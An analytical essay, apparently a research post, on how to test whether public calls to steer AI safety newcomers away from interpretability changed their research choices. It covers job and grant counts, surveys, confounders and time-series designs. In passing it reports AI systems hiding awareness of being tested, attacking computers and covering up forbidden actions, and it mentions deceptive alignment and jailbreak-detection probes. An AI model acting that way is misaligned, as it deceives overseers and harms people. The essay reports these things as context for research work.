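The adverts then need sorting. For *Identifying the AI Development Workforce*, researchers at CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, had experts label a set of job adverts, then built a text classifier to find AI development jobs in a much larger collection. Adverts could be sorted by agenda in the same way, but many don't name one. A "research engineer, safety" might join an interpretability team or a control team. General adverts should therefore have their own category. If an analyst dropped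 them, a lab that merged its interpretability and control adverts into one general advert would seem to have stopped hiring for both.

Some listings are not vacancies. *Are there enough opportunities for AI safety specialists* found that six of the 72 research and engineering listings it examined on an earlier version of the board were only invitations to express interest.

Employers also repeat adverts, which can push the count in the wrong direction. Suppose 20 of 100 vacancies are in interpretability, and newcomers take the advice to go elsewhere. Ten of the interpretability jobs stay unfilled, so the employers advertise them again, and the board now has 30 interpretability adverts out of 110. The agenda's share has risen from 20% to 27% because newcomers left it. Matching adverts by employer, title and text would catch most repeats, although a lab may also use one standing advert to hire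 several people.

### Why entry-level jobs need a separate count

Most vacancies are out of reach for the newcomers the calls addressed. 80,000 Hours' *Understanding trends in our AI job postings* says readers will probably need more experience before aiming for most roles on the board. In the *AIS Hiring Snapshot*, only 11 of the 69 roles state a minimum number of years' experience, and the median minimum is four. Since so few adverts give a number, an analyst would have to judge from the title and duties whether a beginner could get the job.

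Counting senior and entry-level jobs together can hide what is available to newcomers. For example, a board might list 100 research jobs, 30 of them in interpretability. Of the 100, 20 are open to newcomers, including eight in interpretability. If a company then advertises 20 senior interpretability posts, interpretability's share of all jobs rises from 30% to 42%, but its share of the jobs open to newcomers stays at 40%.

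However, the same early look at the board found just 28 entry-level research and software engineering roles in the United States, so a single advert changes an agenda's share by almost four percentage points. One employer's hiring plans could easily change it more. 80,000 Hours saw fewer safety-relevant postings from OpenAI over one year and more from Google DeepMind, and the two companies have different mixes of agendas. Several years of entry-level postings, grouped by employer, would show a trend more reliably than one year's total.

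### Releasing counts without exposing applicants

Funders have good reasons to keep applications confidential. A rejected applicant may not want an employer to know that they were trying to leave, and *Introducing Lightcone Commons* says that funders who want to take part must be trusted to keep confidences. As a compromise, the LTFF's *The Grant Decision Boundary* describes fictionalised versions of grants that the fund narrowly accepted or rejected. These give donors an idea of what more money would buy, but nobody can calculate a share from them because they are fictionalised.

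Counts would be safer and more useful. For each round and agenda, a funder could publish how many people applied, how many of them were first-time applicants, and how many in each group got a grant. The form should also ask whether this would be the applicant's first or second alignment project, because experienced researchers can be first-time applicants too. The funder would need to keep its list of agendas fixed or, if the list changed, publish one round's counts under both the old and new lists.

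Counts for small groups can reveal individual applicants' results. If a table showed that three newcomers had applied in agent foundations and none had won a grant, anyone who knew they had applied would learn that the fund had turned them down. The funder could avoid this by merging small agendas or adding up several rounds. Hiding any group smaller than, say, five is less reliable, because readers could recover a single hidden number by subtracting the others from the total.

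The LTFF's successor, the Transformative AI Fund, has promised something similar for its awards. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* commits the fund to regular reports, quarterly at first, with totals by cause area and grant size. The totals will include grants too sensitive to list individually. The first report is due before the end of 2026. The reports could also cover applications by agenda with one additional table.

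Lightcone Commons could do even better, because several funders draw on the same pool of applications and it plans a round roughly every three months. It could count each person once, even if several funders considered them. In its first round, it would need to report the applications it inherited from the LTFF separately, by their original submission date.

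## What newcomers say and where they go

Counts of applications, papers and grants can show that an agenda's share grew or shrank, but not whether anyone changed their mind. Finding that out requires asking newcomers why they chose an agenda, or following the same people over time to see which agendas they enter and leave.

The comparison has to follow the same people over time, because a group's average also changes when its membership does. Surveys of effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good, showed AI risk gaining support as a cause and global poverty losing it between 2015 and 2020. The research organisation Rethink Priorities, which analysed the surveys, warned that some earlier respondents might have dropped out while people with other priorities joined.

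### A switch that no call explains

In December 2024, the month of Wentworth's call, a newcomer named Daniel Tan announced in *Why I'm Moving from Mechanistic to Prosaic Interpretability* (Tan, 2024) that he was changing fields. He had once been convinced that sparse autoencoders would let researchers understand language models end to end. He built a tool for the method at a hackathon, then worked on extending it in the training phase for Nanda's stream in MATS's summer 2024 cohort, with middling results. He also looked for the circuits that make Gemma 2B, a small open model, refuse requests, and found little of interest. He came to think that the insides of models are too messy for the field's existing theories.

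Tan was more impressed by Owain Evans, whose group had shown, for example, that a model trained on "A is B" often fails to learn that B is A. Tan coined the term "prosaic interpretability" for building up an understanding of models from observations like this, without relying on a theory of how networks work. He said he hadn't got very far after six months, partly because he lacked mentors and collaborators, managed himself poorly and had mediocre research taste. He thought the biggest reason was a lack of motivation, because he didn't enjoy working on fundamental methods. He was due to start at MATS with Evans in January.

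Tan was in Nanda's MATS stream in one cohort and Evans's in the next, but he credits none of the calls for the move and doesn't complain of crowding. He thought the wider world was becoming more optimistic about interpretability just as he was losing faith in it, and he felt conflicted about leaving. A count of participants by stream would still make his move look like a success for the calls. Wentworth's call was probably too late to matter, since most mentors in the later cohort had already closed their applications. Segerie's essay is harder to rule out, because Tan could have read it a year earlier and remembered it when his experiments failed.

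His complaints also resemble those that Nanda's team published a year later. Disappointing results may lead established researchers to call for people to leave an agenda, and may separately lead newcomers to leave it. Calls and departures would then occur together even if no newcomer read a call.

### People who credit an essay, and people who stay

Few newcomers seem to have publicly credited a redirection call with changing their agenda, though most people who switch never write about it. The nearest parallel is the case of Michael Page, a lawyer who had been working in order to donate his earnings. According to the December 2018 review by 80,000 Hours, he gave this up because of the organisation's article on talent gaps and later worked on AI policy at OpenAI. Page estimated that without 80,000 Hours he would still have got into such work, but two years later. This account comes from the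 organisation that published the article, in a document that also set out its fundraising targets.

The clearest cases of people who read a call and stayed are established researchers such as Gao. Nanda read Segerie's essay in draft and stayed, but changed course two years later. If someone had surveyed Segerie's readers in 2024, Nanda would have counted as unpersuaded.

Other career stories mostly feature people and programmes. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (Bergal, 2026) collects several from people whose work Bergal considers important, though she says she partly cherry-picked them. Nanda got into interpretability through a job offer from Anthropic, where he had what he calls a fantastic mentor, Chris Olah, and found that the work suited him. Marius Hobbhahn went through MATS in early 2023 and decided that the biggest problem was deceptive alignment, in which a model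 only pretends to share its developers' aims. He saw nobody building evaluations for it, so he founded Apollo Research. The calls later recommended this kind of move to a neglected problem, but he made it before any of them existed, and some newcomers would do the same in any year.

### Wentworth's selection model

A call might also change where people start without changing where they end up. In *The Field of AI Alignment*, Wentworth imagines two new researchers. Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to reveal what it knows. She learns why it is hard, realises she is getting nowhere and moves to technical governance. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides in front of a human judge. He produces some toy results, feels he is making progress and keeps going, and funders keep paying him. Anyone can see that Bob has results,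 but it is very hard to measure whether they help humanity survive. If this happens across the field, most people end up working on tractable problems, whether or not those are the valuable ones.

Suppose 100 newcomers arrive. Everyone who starts on a tractable agenda stays with it, but only a fifth of those who start on a hard problem are still working on it two years later. The rest have switched to tractable work.

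| | Start on a hard problem | Still on it after two years |
|---|---|---|
| No call | 20 | 4 |
| Successful call | 40 | 8 |

The call has doubled the number of people who try hard problems, a 20-point change in first choices, but after two years its effect on the field is four points. Under these assumptions, the lasting effect is the effect on first choices multiplied by the fraction who persist. Someone looking at application data would consider the call a great success, though its effect would probably go unnoticed in a count of researchers. Entry and persistence therefore need to be measured separately, by recording each person's first agenda and checking whether they are still on it one and two years later.

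The model applies most strongly to calls like Wentworth's own. Nanda suggested model organisms and Segerie suggested benchmarks, and both can produce results quickly, so people who moved there would be more likely to stay. Wentworth's remedy is to bring in physicists because, in his experience, they see ways into the hard problems and so have less reason to give up. But Alice and Bob are hypothetical, and he gives no figures for how many real people like Alice leave. Tan's six months look a lot like Alice's, though he spent them in an agenda where many beginners publish within months.

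### Following applicants and alumni

MATS could measure some of this from its own files. About a quarter of the applicants to cohort 10.0 had applied before, but the form had only a yes-or-no question about this. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* recommends recording which cohort people are returning from and whether a stream ranked them then. If MATS also compared the agendas each person requested across applications, it could see who had switched.

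Streams ranked 15.2% of returning applicants but only 6.2% of first-timers, so returning applicants made up 86 (46%) of the 188 ranked people who had answered the question. Those 86 had applied to MATS at least once before the DeepMind post appeared, which strengthens the case for counting first-timers separately. Returning applicants are a useful panel for studying switches between agendas, but someone turned down by an interpretability stream may try a control stream only to improve their chances.

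In the first half of 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, and 72 of them (46%) replied. It asked about their current work, job applications, publications, career plans and what they had found valuable in the programme. It reported no question on why they had chosen or left an agenda, but some of the answers are relevant. One person was considering AI governance because it seemed short of technical knowledge, which is nearly Segerie's argument. Another was about to join Anthropic's model organisms team. A third wanted to work out how to split networks into parts, so that mechanistic interpretability could "get started properly". All three replied months after Segerie's essay was published, but MATS doesn't seem to have asked whether they had read it.

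The replies are also a poor guide to persistence. Of the 72 respondents, 78% were doing alignment research, which is 56 people out of roughly 157 alumni. The true figure could be as low as 36% if all the non-respondents had left the field, or as high as 90% if they had all stayed. People who have left are probably less interested in responding. MATS said it was separately researching where each alumnus had ended up, mostly from public information. That avoids the non-response problem, and recording each person's agenda after 12 and 24 months would make it a measure of persistence.

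### How 80,000 Hours counted changed plans

80,000 Hours spent years trying to find out whether its advice changed careers, which is much like finding out whether an essay changes agendas. In an early survey, it asked users whether it had made them change their career plans significantly, adding "Please be brutally honest." In response, 66 said yes and 139 said no. Staff then read what each person had intended before and after, and judged which changes were significant. 80,000 Hours' *Plan change analysis and cost effectiveness* (2014) reports a total of 107 significant changes by December 2013, and its *Update on number of significant plan changes* (2016) reports 453 two years later.

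80,000 Hours first defined a plan change as a shift of at least 20% in someone's confidence that they would pursue a path, with a plausible story linking the shift to 80,000 Hours. *New definition of a significant plan change* dropped this definition, partly because a 20% shift was hard to measure and partly because it "confused causation with attribution". Under the new rule, people had to report that 80,000 Hours had caused them to change their intended path in a way they believed would increase their impact. Considering an option and rejecting it didn't count, nor did doing an internship in another area and then returning to the original field. A study of agendas could use the same rule, so that a weekend hackathon on AI control would not count as leaving interpretability.

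The answers came from people already well disposed to 80,000 Hours. 80,000 Hours' *We've caused 188 significant plan changes* (2015) describes a survey that the organisation promoted through its own newsletter and blog, with a $200 prize draw. Of 218 respondents, 85 said yes, but readers who felt they had benefited had more reason to respond. 80,000 Hours' *End of year update on plan changes* attributes 59% of the 2016 total of plan changes, weighted by impact, to its online tools, workshops and coaching, which means that many of the respondents had just had personal help from the people asking.

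By the end of 2018, 80,000 Hours had recorded 2,140 positive changes, rated 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 by how much good it expected them to do. It tried to discount each rating for the chance that the change would have happened anyway. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, then contacted some of the people behind the top-rated changes and asked in more detail what they would have done without 80,000 Hours. Some of them described a much smaller role for it. 80,000 Hours' *Our mistakes* reports that five changes rated 100 or more failed a later, stricter standard, and that Cotra thought the 2018 evaluation had overstated the organisation's effect on the tracked changes by a factor of two. People could have overstated its role without lying, because "Did this cause you to change your plans?" is a different question from "What would you have done otherwise?" and is much easier to say yes to.

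The 2020 review by 80,000 Hours reported only 11 net new "top plan changes" under the stricter system, alongside 188 that met a quicker set of criteria. The organisation-wide table in its review of 2023 to mid-2025 covers staff, costs and hours of engagement. For a redirection call, the equivalent of engagement hours would be page views and karma, which give some indication of how many people saw the call but not of whether they heeded it.

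People can also respond to a distorted version of a message. In early 2020, 80,000 Hours staff asked several highly engaged effective altruists what they thought the organisation believed. The respondents thought it valued AI careers, relative to its other long-term priorities, two to five times as highly as it really did. Similarly, after Nanda's advice to undecided people has passed through a few conversations, a newcomer might hear that interpretability is finished.

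### One question asked four ways

Open Philanthropy surveyed people already in the field about what had led them there. It ran the survey between September and November 2020, offering each person $200 for what it guessed would take about three hours, and 217 of the 242 people it invited replied. With a response rate of 90%, self-selection is a minor worry. The invitation list is a bigger one, because it consisted mainly of people whose careers the funder and its advisers thought valuable, and Alice might not have been on it if she had burned out. Two to four years also often passed between someone's first contact with these ideas and the point at which an adviser might recommend them, so a similar survey might not reach many people who entered the field after the DeepMind post until 2028 or later.

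Respondents first thought of anything that had increased their expected impact and chose the four most important factors. Later they rated a list of 34 organisations, writings and discussion venues, and picked the top three. The results depended a good deal on the method. Open Philanthropy came first or second when its name was on the list, and 13th or 15th when people had to supply their own answers. A close look at 50 responses found that about a fifth were inconsistent, because the person had named one organisation, work or venue among their top factors but chose another over it when they saw the list. The analysis suggests that people asked whether an organisation helped them sometimes answer whether they like it instead. Asking newcomers whether Nanda influenced them would therefore partly measure how much they like Nanda.

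When the funder repeated the survey in 2023 with 329 people, 25% listed a university group among their top four influences without prompting, and 20% listed 80,000 Hours. Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing, a large body of work spanning many years, was listed by 11%, and LessWrong by 4%. The last few entries in the table have five mentions each, and a single essay about interpretability might get fewer. Bergal warns that the funder found respondents in an ad hoc way, partly through organisations that recruit people into the field, and that knowing who was asking may have primed them. When 80,000 Hours surveyed its own users in 2022, 61% said that it had influenced their careers most. The two surveys reached different groups of people, but who ran each survey may also have affected the answers.

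### Causes and justifications

Both surveys were about how people came to do this kind of work. Asking why they chose one agenda over another is harder, because everyone in a research field has arguments ready. An argument caused the choice only if the person would have chosen differently without it, and people can think of arguments that justify a choice after making it. Wentworth's third invented newcomer, Carol, briefly sees the hard part of a problem, has no idea how to approach it, and turns back within seconds to something easier. She finds a reason afterwards, perhaps that the easier version will still be useful. Wentworth predicts that if someone talked her out of that reason, she would quickly find another.

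A redirection call can serve the same purpose. A fellow whose interpretability experiments keep failing can decide to leave, then read Segerie and cite him as the reason. Tan wrote his post after securing his place with Evans, so he may also have thought of some of his arguments after making his decision.

Faulty memory, self-image and politeness also distort the answers. Someone who moved away from interpretability over a year may later remember one striking essay and forget that the change was gradual. Researchers like to think that they follow the evidence, so they may credit their own results even if an essay taught them to see those results as failures. Respondents who want to be agreeable will credit the essay even if their own results changed their minds, especially if the person who wrote it is also selecting the fellows. These errors bias the answers in different directions, and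 nobody has measured which is larger.

### Questions worth asking

The best protection against faulty memory is to record people's plans before they read the call. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, a 2025 survey of 111 AI experts, is a partial precedent because it examined how exposure to different safety arguments shifted their views. But views are easier to change than plans, so the questions for newcomers should be about projects.

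| Weak question | Better question | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Did this essay change your mind? | If each of these agendas had a place for you, which three would you most like to work on, in order? (Ask before and after reading.) | Does not rely on memory |
| Why did you leave interpretability? | When did you first think of leaving, and what had happened in the month before? | Asks for events before reasons |
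| Have you read any of these posts? | Which of these posts have you read, and what did each one recommend? (Include an invented title.) | Catches false recall and garbled versions |
| Would you have switched anyway? | The day before you read it, what were you planning to work on next, and had you applied? | Can be checked against application forms |
| Are you still working on alignment? | What is your current project, and which agenda is it part of? (Ask after 12 and 24 months.) | Separates persistence from entry |

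Asking newcomers for probabilities as well as a ranking can reveal changes that the ranking misses. Someone might give themselves a 60% chance of starting an interpretability project next and a 20% chance of a control project, then say 45% and 35% after reading. Their ranking would stay the same, even though 15 percentage points had moved from interpretability to control. 80,000 Hours found this kind of shift too hard to measure, but it becomes easier when people state the numbers both times. It would also help to ask how much they would mind getting their second choice, because Nanda's advice was meant for people who wouldn't mind much.

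Answers given minutes after reading an essay will overstate its effect, because respondents can guess what the researcher hopes to find and may forget the argument before applications open. Some would also have changed their plans without reading it, so a study needs a comparison group, ideally one chosen at random. The project each person eventually starts should count for more than how they ranked agendas before or after reading. Someone who ranks control first after reading the essay, then accepts a place in an interpretability stream, was persuaded by the call but did not heed it.

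## Funding, tools, mentors and other rival explanations

Someone who reads a call, agrees with it and then changes agenda may still have moved for another reason, such as a new grant or a favourite mentor offering different projects. These confounders occur at about the same time as the call and could cause the same shift. Most of them should leave traces that the call would not, because they reach different people or reach them at different times.

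### Why interpretability was popular

Nanda gave three reasons for interpretability's popularity, according to Wiblin's summary of their July 2025 interview. Interpretability is "an enormous nerd snipe", meaning a puzzle that clever people can't leave alone, because it offers the romance of understanding an alien mind. Beginners can learn it from ARENA's tutorials and Nanda's guides, while newer areas of safety have less teaching material. Getting started also takes less computing power than in most machine learning research.

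These reasons help explain why interpretability's share is high, but only something that changes can explain a change in the share. The puzzle was presumably as absorbing in 2025 as in 2023, but the teaching had changed. In 2024, for instance, ARENA added material on evaluating language models, which reduced interpretability's advantage. A student who then chose evaluations may simply have enjoyed that part of the course. If so, the shift would appear among people who took the course after the material was added, while people who taught themselves from older guides would keep choosing interpretability.

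### Tools, coding agents and better models to study

Nanda released TransformerLens, a library for reading and changing a language model's internal activity, in 2022. SAELens, a library for sparse autoencoders, followed in early 2024. That July, DeepMind published a large set of ready-made sparse autoencoders for its Gemma 2 models. By Wiblin's account, making them took 20 petabytes of storage and about as much computing power as GPT-3, so newcomers got free access to autoencoders they could not have built themselves. TransformerLens came out before Segerie's essay of August 2023, and the other two releases came after it. His call could have put some people off interpretability while easier entry brought in as many others.

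Anthropic made its circuit-tracing tools public in May 2025, between the negative results on sparse autoencoders described below and Nanda's interview. A year later came a tool that suits pragmatic work. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a language model to describe a snapshot of internal activity in words, and a second copy to reconstruct the activity from the description. Anthropic used the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases where the model believed it was in a test but didn't say so. The team released the code and trained versions for popular open models on 7 May 2026. A newcomer who had never heard of the DeepMind post might have started an auditing project that summer because the tool made it easy. (The release can't explain the boom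 at the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, whose deadline was the next day.)

A tool's effect is fairly easy to recognise, because the projects it attracts use it. An analyst could check which libraries each paper's public code imports, and whether an agenda's growth began when a library came out. If an essay caused the growth, it should also have drawn people who use other tools, or none.

Coding agents are harder to account for because they help with almost everything. Anthropic released an early version of its agent Claude Code in February 2025, and agents then improved so quickly that no single date marks their arrival. They help most where writing code was the main obstacle, and less where a newcomer needs a large computing budget, a mathematical idea or a mentor's time. Interpretability might gain more than other agendas, because an agent can run many small experiments on an open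 model without supervision. But it might also lose its lead, because a newcomer with an agent has less need of good tutorials and libraries. If agents caused a shift, it should be largest among people with little programming experience and affect several empirical agendas at once.

The models that people study have changed too. In his talk on the pivot, Nanda pointed out that researchers could now study a model's awareness of being tested in a way they couldn't a year before. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model in his team's favourite example, came out at the end of September 2025, about two months before the DeepMind post. Newcomers could have decided to study this behaviour without reading any call. If so, their projects would cluster around the new models and behaviours, whereas a call for pragmatism should also change how people choose problems on older models.

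### Money on both sides of the calls

A grant reaches particular people on a known date. If funding caused a shift, the groups that received money should move first, followed by anyone planning a project around the funder's next deadline. Newcomers who fund their own work should hardly move, whereas an essay could persuade them at any time.

New funding arrived before and after each of the 2025 calls. Open Philanthropy's $40 million request for proposals closed to new applicants on 15 April 2025, five months before 80,000 Hours released the Nanda interview. Goodfire, an interpretability start-up, raised $50 million in April 2025 and $150 million in February 2026, two months after the DeepMind post. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project opened in July 2025. If Open Philanthropy took about six months to assess proposals and pay out grants, grantees would have started work around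 October 2025 and published their first papers in 2026, at the same time as any newcomers who had acted on Nanda's advice.

Funders supported different kinds of work. Open Philanthropy favoured pragmatic interpretability in its request for proposals. Investment in Goodfire creates interpretability jobs, which could attract the undecided people whom Nanda wanted to send elsewhere. An analyst would need to match each newcomer with the funding they had, not just track total spending.

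Funders can also affect people who never apply to them. The 2024 donors to MATS included Open Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund. If one of these funders had lost interest in interpretability, MATS might have offered fewer interpretability places, and newcomers would have noticed only that the list of mentors was shorter.

### When the mentors change first

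The mix of research areas among mentors can change substantially without any action by donors or newcomers. For winter 2024–25, MATS accepted 7 of the 24 interpretability researchers who applied to mentor (29%) and 11 of the 18 applicants from oversight and control (61%). Interpretability researchers made up 28% of all mentor applicants but 18% of those accepted. This ten-point drop is as large as one might hope for from a very successful essay, and it happened before newcomers had chosen anything.

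Nanda was one of the 12 advisers who rated the prospective mentors. Half of the 12 worked on some kind of interpretability, so outsiders to the agenda were not solely responsible for the low acceptance rate. MATS has not published the individual ratings, and Nanda may have rated his colleagues generously. But he could influence the number of interpretability places about a year before he gave his advice publicly. Selection is also getting stricter, as the number of mentor applicants rose from 87 to 115 for summer 2025.

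A mentor who stays but changes research direction can affect what newcomers work on just as much. In spring 2024, the interpretability team at Google DeepMind mainly aimed to scale sparse autoencoders to larger models and do more basic science on them. By the end of 2025, the team had given up on complete reverse-engineering. Two people with identical interests who joined its leader's MATS stream a year apart would have been offered different projects.

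Anthropic's team is going through a similar change. Lindsey announced it on 3 December 2026, so newcomers have not yet had a full application round in which to respond. However, the team's priorities had been shifting over the past year, and its fellows may already have been getting different projects. In Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), *Circuits Updates*, a fellow improves the Jacobian lens, a method the team had recently introduced for reading out the concepts a model represents partway through its calculations. The code, trained lenses and an online demonstration are public. If many more papers use the lens in 2027, the most likely reasons are that the team supervised people who used it and made the tools available to everyone else.

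If mentors caused a move to pragmatic work, it would happen abruptly, with a new cohort, and only in the streams whose mentors had changed. Applicants' first choices of agenda would stay the same. If the essay had persuaded the applicants themselves, some would have proposed pragmatic projects to mentors who still preferred ambitious work.

### Bad news about sparse autoencoders

Research results are the most troublesome confounder, because, as Tan's case suggests, they can persuade newcomers and the author of a call separately.

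Sparse autoencoders were the field's biggest bet in 2024. In a February 2025 preprint, Kantamneni and Engels (2025) remarked that few studies had found that the method did not help with practical tasks, and their own study added another. They and their co-authors repeatedly found an apparent advantage for sparse autoencoders that disappeared when they tried hard to build a good simple alternative. "This was discouraging because we really wanted SAEs to win!" they wrote in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*. According to the published version, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), simple methods did similarly well even at spotting poor-quality data, which had seemed to be a strength of sparse autoencoders.

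The following month, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at DeepMind reported a test in *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*. They compared two ways of detecting harmful requests, including ones that a user had disguised with a jailbreak, a prompt designed to bypass a model's safety training. One was the standard method, a linear probe, which is a simple classifier that uses one direction in the model's internal activity. The other was a classifier that could use only a few of a sparse autoencoder's features. The team expected this restriction to make the classifier work better on unfamiliar requests, because with only a few meaningful features to choose from, it should be less likely to rely on accidental patterns in the training examples.

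They trained both kinds of classifier on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 from different datasets, including jailbreaks absent from the training set. The linear probe was nearly perfect on the unfamiliar examples. A single sparse autoencoder feature couldn't fit even the training examples. About 20 features fit them and also worked on new examples of the familiar kind, but did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones. Further training of the autoencoder on chat data closed only about half the gap.

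Smith and his co-authors would not have changed direction because of this experiment alone. But other groups had also reported disappointing results, on probing, on steering models and on making them forget dangerous knowledge. The team decided to give fundamental work on sparse autoencoders a lower priority and speculated that the field had over-invested in them. Six of the eight authors later signed the DeepMind call of December 2025, as did three of the five authors of *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*

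The results helped produce the call, but newcomers could read them nine months before it or run into the same trouble in their own experiments. The results are therefore a common cause of the call and of departures. Suppose that 100 newcomers have worked with sparse autoencoders, and 30% of them leave interpretability because their experiments fail. Another 100 have not worked with them, and 10% of this group leave for various reasons. Nobody leaves because of the call, but people who have used sparse autoencoders are more interested in it, so 80 of them read it, compared with 20 of the others.

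| | Read the call | Left | Did not read it | Left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used sparse autoencoders | 80 | 24 | 20 | 6 |
| Did not use them | 20 | 2 | 80 | 8 |
| Everyone | 100 | 26 | 100 | 14 |

In this example, readers of the call leave almost twice as often as non-readers (26% against 14%), even though the call has had no effect. The difference disappears when readers are compared with non-readers who have the same experience with the method. Here the analyst only needs to know who had used sparse autoencoders, but a real analyst would also want to know how their projects had gone.

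When people left and what they moved to would also help distinguish these explanations. People who responded to the published results should have started abandoning sparse autoencoders in spring 2025, but they had no particular reason to leave interpretability altogether. Subhash Kantamneni, for example, led the discouraging study, and by 2026 he was at Anthropic and a main author on the natural language autoencoders work. People who left because interpretability was crowded should have left the field regardless of which method they used, and mostly after September 2025.

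Newcomers could also see some of the causes of Anthropic's update for themselves. Lindsey wrote that models are getting better at reasoning without writing it down, which makes it harder to catch problems by reading their output. AI systems had also attacked real people's computers and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and these incidents needed to be investigated. A student who read about them in the summer of 2026 might have chosen to work on monitoring because of the news. Interest prompted by the news should rise after each incident and extend to people who don't follow alignment forums.

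### Calls that follow a shift

A call can also result from the change it seems to cause. The DeepMind team, for instance, had been changing course for about a year before its post. *GDM Interp Progress Updates*, Google DeepMind's list of the team's posts, includes a notice that the team was hiring for applied interpretability even before its negative results on sparse autoencoders. By December 2025, anyone who followed the team closely had seen several signs of its new direction.

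Suppose the pragmatic share of new interpretability projects is 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% in four successive half-years, and a call appears just before the last. The share averages 30% before the call and is 50% after it, so a simple comparison suggests that the call raised it by 20 points. But the share was already rising by ten points every half-year and would have reached 50% anyway. The author may have written the call because more and more colleagues agreed with it.

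People tend to complain of crowding when it is at its worst, so a crowded agenda's share of projects may fall after a call to leave it even if nobody heeds the call. Segerie cited an ARENA round in which 14 of the 16 projects were on interpretability. If the usual share was 70%, the next round of the same size would have about 11 on average, a fall of almost 20 percentage points, simply because an extreme round is usually followed by a more ordinary one. Figures from several rounds before the call would show whether it came at a peak.

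### Growth, opposing calls and private advice

By the time of Nanda's interview, interpretability had grown from a handful of researchers to a couple of hundred in about five years. An agenda with 200 people needs ten times as many recruits to double as one with 20, so the share of any big, established agenda tends to fall as new ones catch up. To separate this from the effect of a call, we can look at other old agendas that nobody had told newcomers to leave. Agent foundations, for example, also lost most of its share of conference safety papers between 2020 and 2025, although Wentworth's call had, if anything, encouraged that kind of work.

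Newcomers also heard calls in the opposite direction. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, January 2025) gave them a long list of things to work on. Its co-authors included Nanda, Conmy and Lindsey. Chughtai, Nanda and Conmy all signed the DeepMind call later that year. However, the paper also listed faults of sparse autoencoders, and Smith and his co-authors referred readers to that list.

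A much more prominent invitation came in autumn 2026. Nick Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, had helped pioneer the study of individual neurons while at OpenAI, then become pessimistic about it. He now argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field misread its early evidence that networks mix unrelated concepts together, and that researchers can understand most neurons even in models with trillions of parameters. In 2023, his project at OpenAI had put the share they could understand at about 1.7%. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, says that one researcher called the essay the most important AI paper of the year. Chris Potts of Stanford thought it little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center put current understanding of top models at less than 0.01%. OpenAI has discussed buying or partnering with Goodfire,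 and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, took a particular interest in Cammarata's work, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*.

Anyone choosing an agenda this winter could have read both Cammarata's optimism in October and Anthropic's change of priorities in December. If one leads 15 of every 100 newcomers to leave ambitious interpretability and the other leads 15 different newcomers to join it, the share working on it stays the same, even though 30 of every 100 acted on what they read. Detecting these moves would require records of individuals' choices.

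Some people hear an argument long before it is public. DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* thanks 16 people for comments on drafts, including Andy Arditi, who later helped run the 2026 workshop, and Lindsey, who leads Anthropic's team. Because Lindsey read the call early and may have influenced it, that team can't serve as an example of what interpretability researchers would have done without it. If private advice matters, the friends and fellows of these 16 people should have moved before December 2025, and strangers only afterwards.

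### Telling the explanations apart

| Confounder | When it changed | Trace that an essay would not leave | Data that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funding | Large rounds in April and July 2025 and February 2026 | Funded groups move first, around deadlines | Each newcomer's funding and start date |
| Teaching | ARENA's evaluations material, 2024 | Only people who took the new course shift | Course records linked to first projects |
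| Tools | 2022, early and mid-2024, May 2025, May 2026 | Growth only in projects that use the tool | Libraries in published code |
| Coding agents | From February 2025, gradually | Weak programmers shift most, across several agendas | Applicants' experience and use of agents |
| Newer models and incidents | September 2025; summer 2026 | Projects cluster around a new model or a news story | Models and behaviours studied, by date |
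| Mentor supply | Winter 2024–25 selection; DeepMind during 2025; Anthropic during 2026 | Places change but first choices don't | Project lists and ranked choices for each stream |
| Sparse autoencoder results | February and March 2025, with private doubts in 2024 | People drop the method, often staying in interpretability | Methods used, and how earlier projects went |
| Shift already under way | During 2025 for DeepMind, during 2026 for Anthropic | The trend starts before the call and doesn't bend | Several rounds of shares from before the call |
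| Unusually crowded round | June 2023 at ARENA | The share falls back at once, then stays level | Earlier and later ARENA project lists |
| Field growth | Throughout | Other established agendas lose share too | Shares for every agenda, by entrants' background |
| Opposing calls | January and December 2025, October 2026 | Many people move but the share stays flat | The same people's plans before and after |
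| Private advice | Months before each call | The authors' circle moves before publication | Dated proposals, and whom people first heard it from |

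## Study designs that could isolate the effect of a call

Nobody can observe what an agenda's share would have been without a call (the counterfactual). Economists and epidemiologists face the same problem when they study new laws and health campaigns, and they usually estimate the counterfactual by extending the trend from before the event or by using the trend among people the event did not reach.

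### Extending the earlier trend

An interrupted time series analysis fits one line to the data from before an event and another to the data from after it:

y = b0 + b1·t + b2·D + b3·(t − T)·D + error

Here y is the agenda's share in period t, T is the publication date, and D is 0 before that date and 1 after it. The coefficient b0 is the starting level, b1 is the trend before the call in points per period, b2 is the jump at publication, and b3 is the change in the trend afterwards. The counterfactual is the earlier trend continued, b0 + b1·t. If a call to leave an agenda worked at once, b2 would be negative, whereas if it spread slowly through courses and reading lists, b3 would be negative instead.

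The term (t − T) is easy to get wrong. The standard tutorial, *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions* (Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini, 2016), originally had t in its place, and Lopez Bernal and colleagues corrected this in a 2020 corrigendum. Suppose interpretability's share is a steady 40% until a call in period 10, then drops by two percentage points and keeps falling by one point per period. The correct equation gives b2 = −2, the immediate drop. The original gives b2 = +8, because it measures the gap between the pre-call and post-call trend lines at period 0. An analyst who mistook this for the immediate effect would report that the call had made interpretability more popular.

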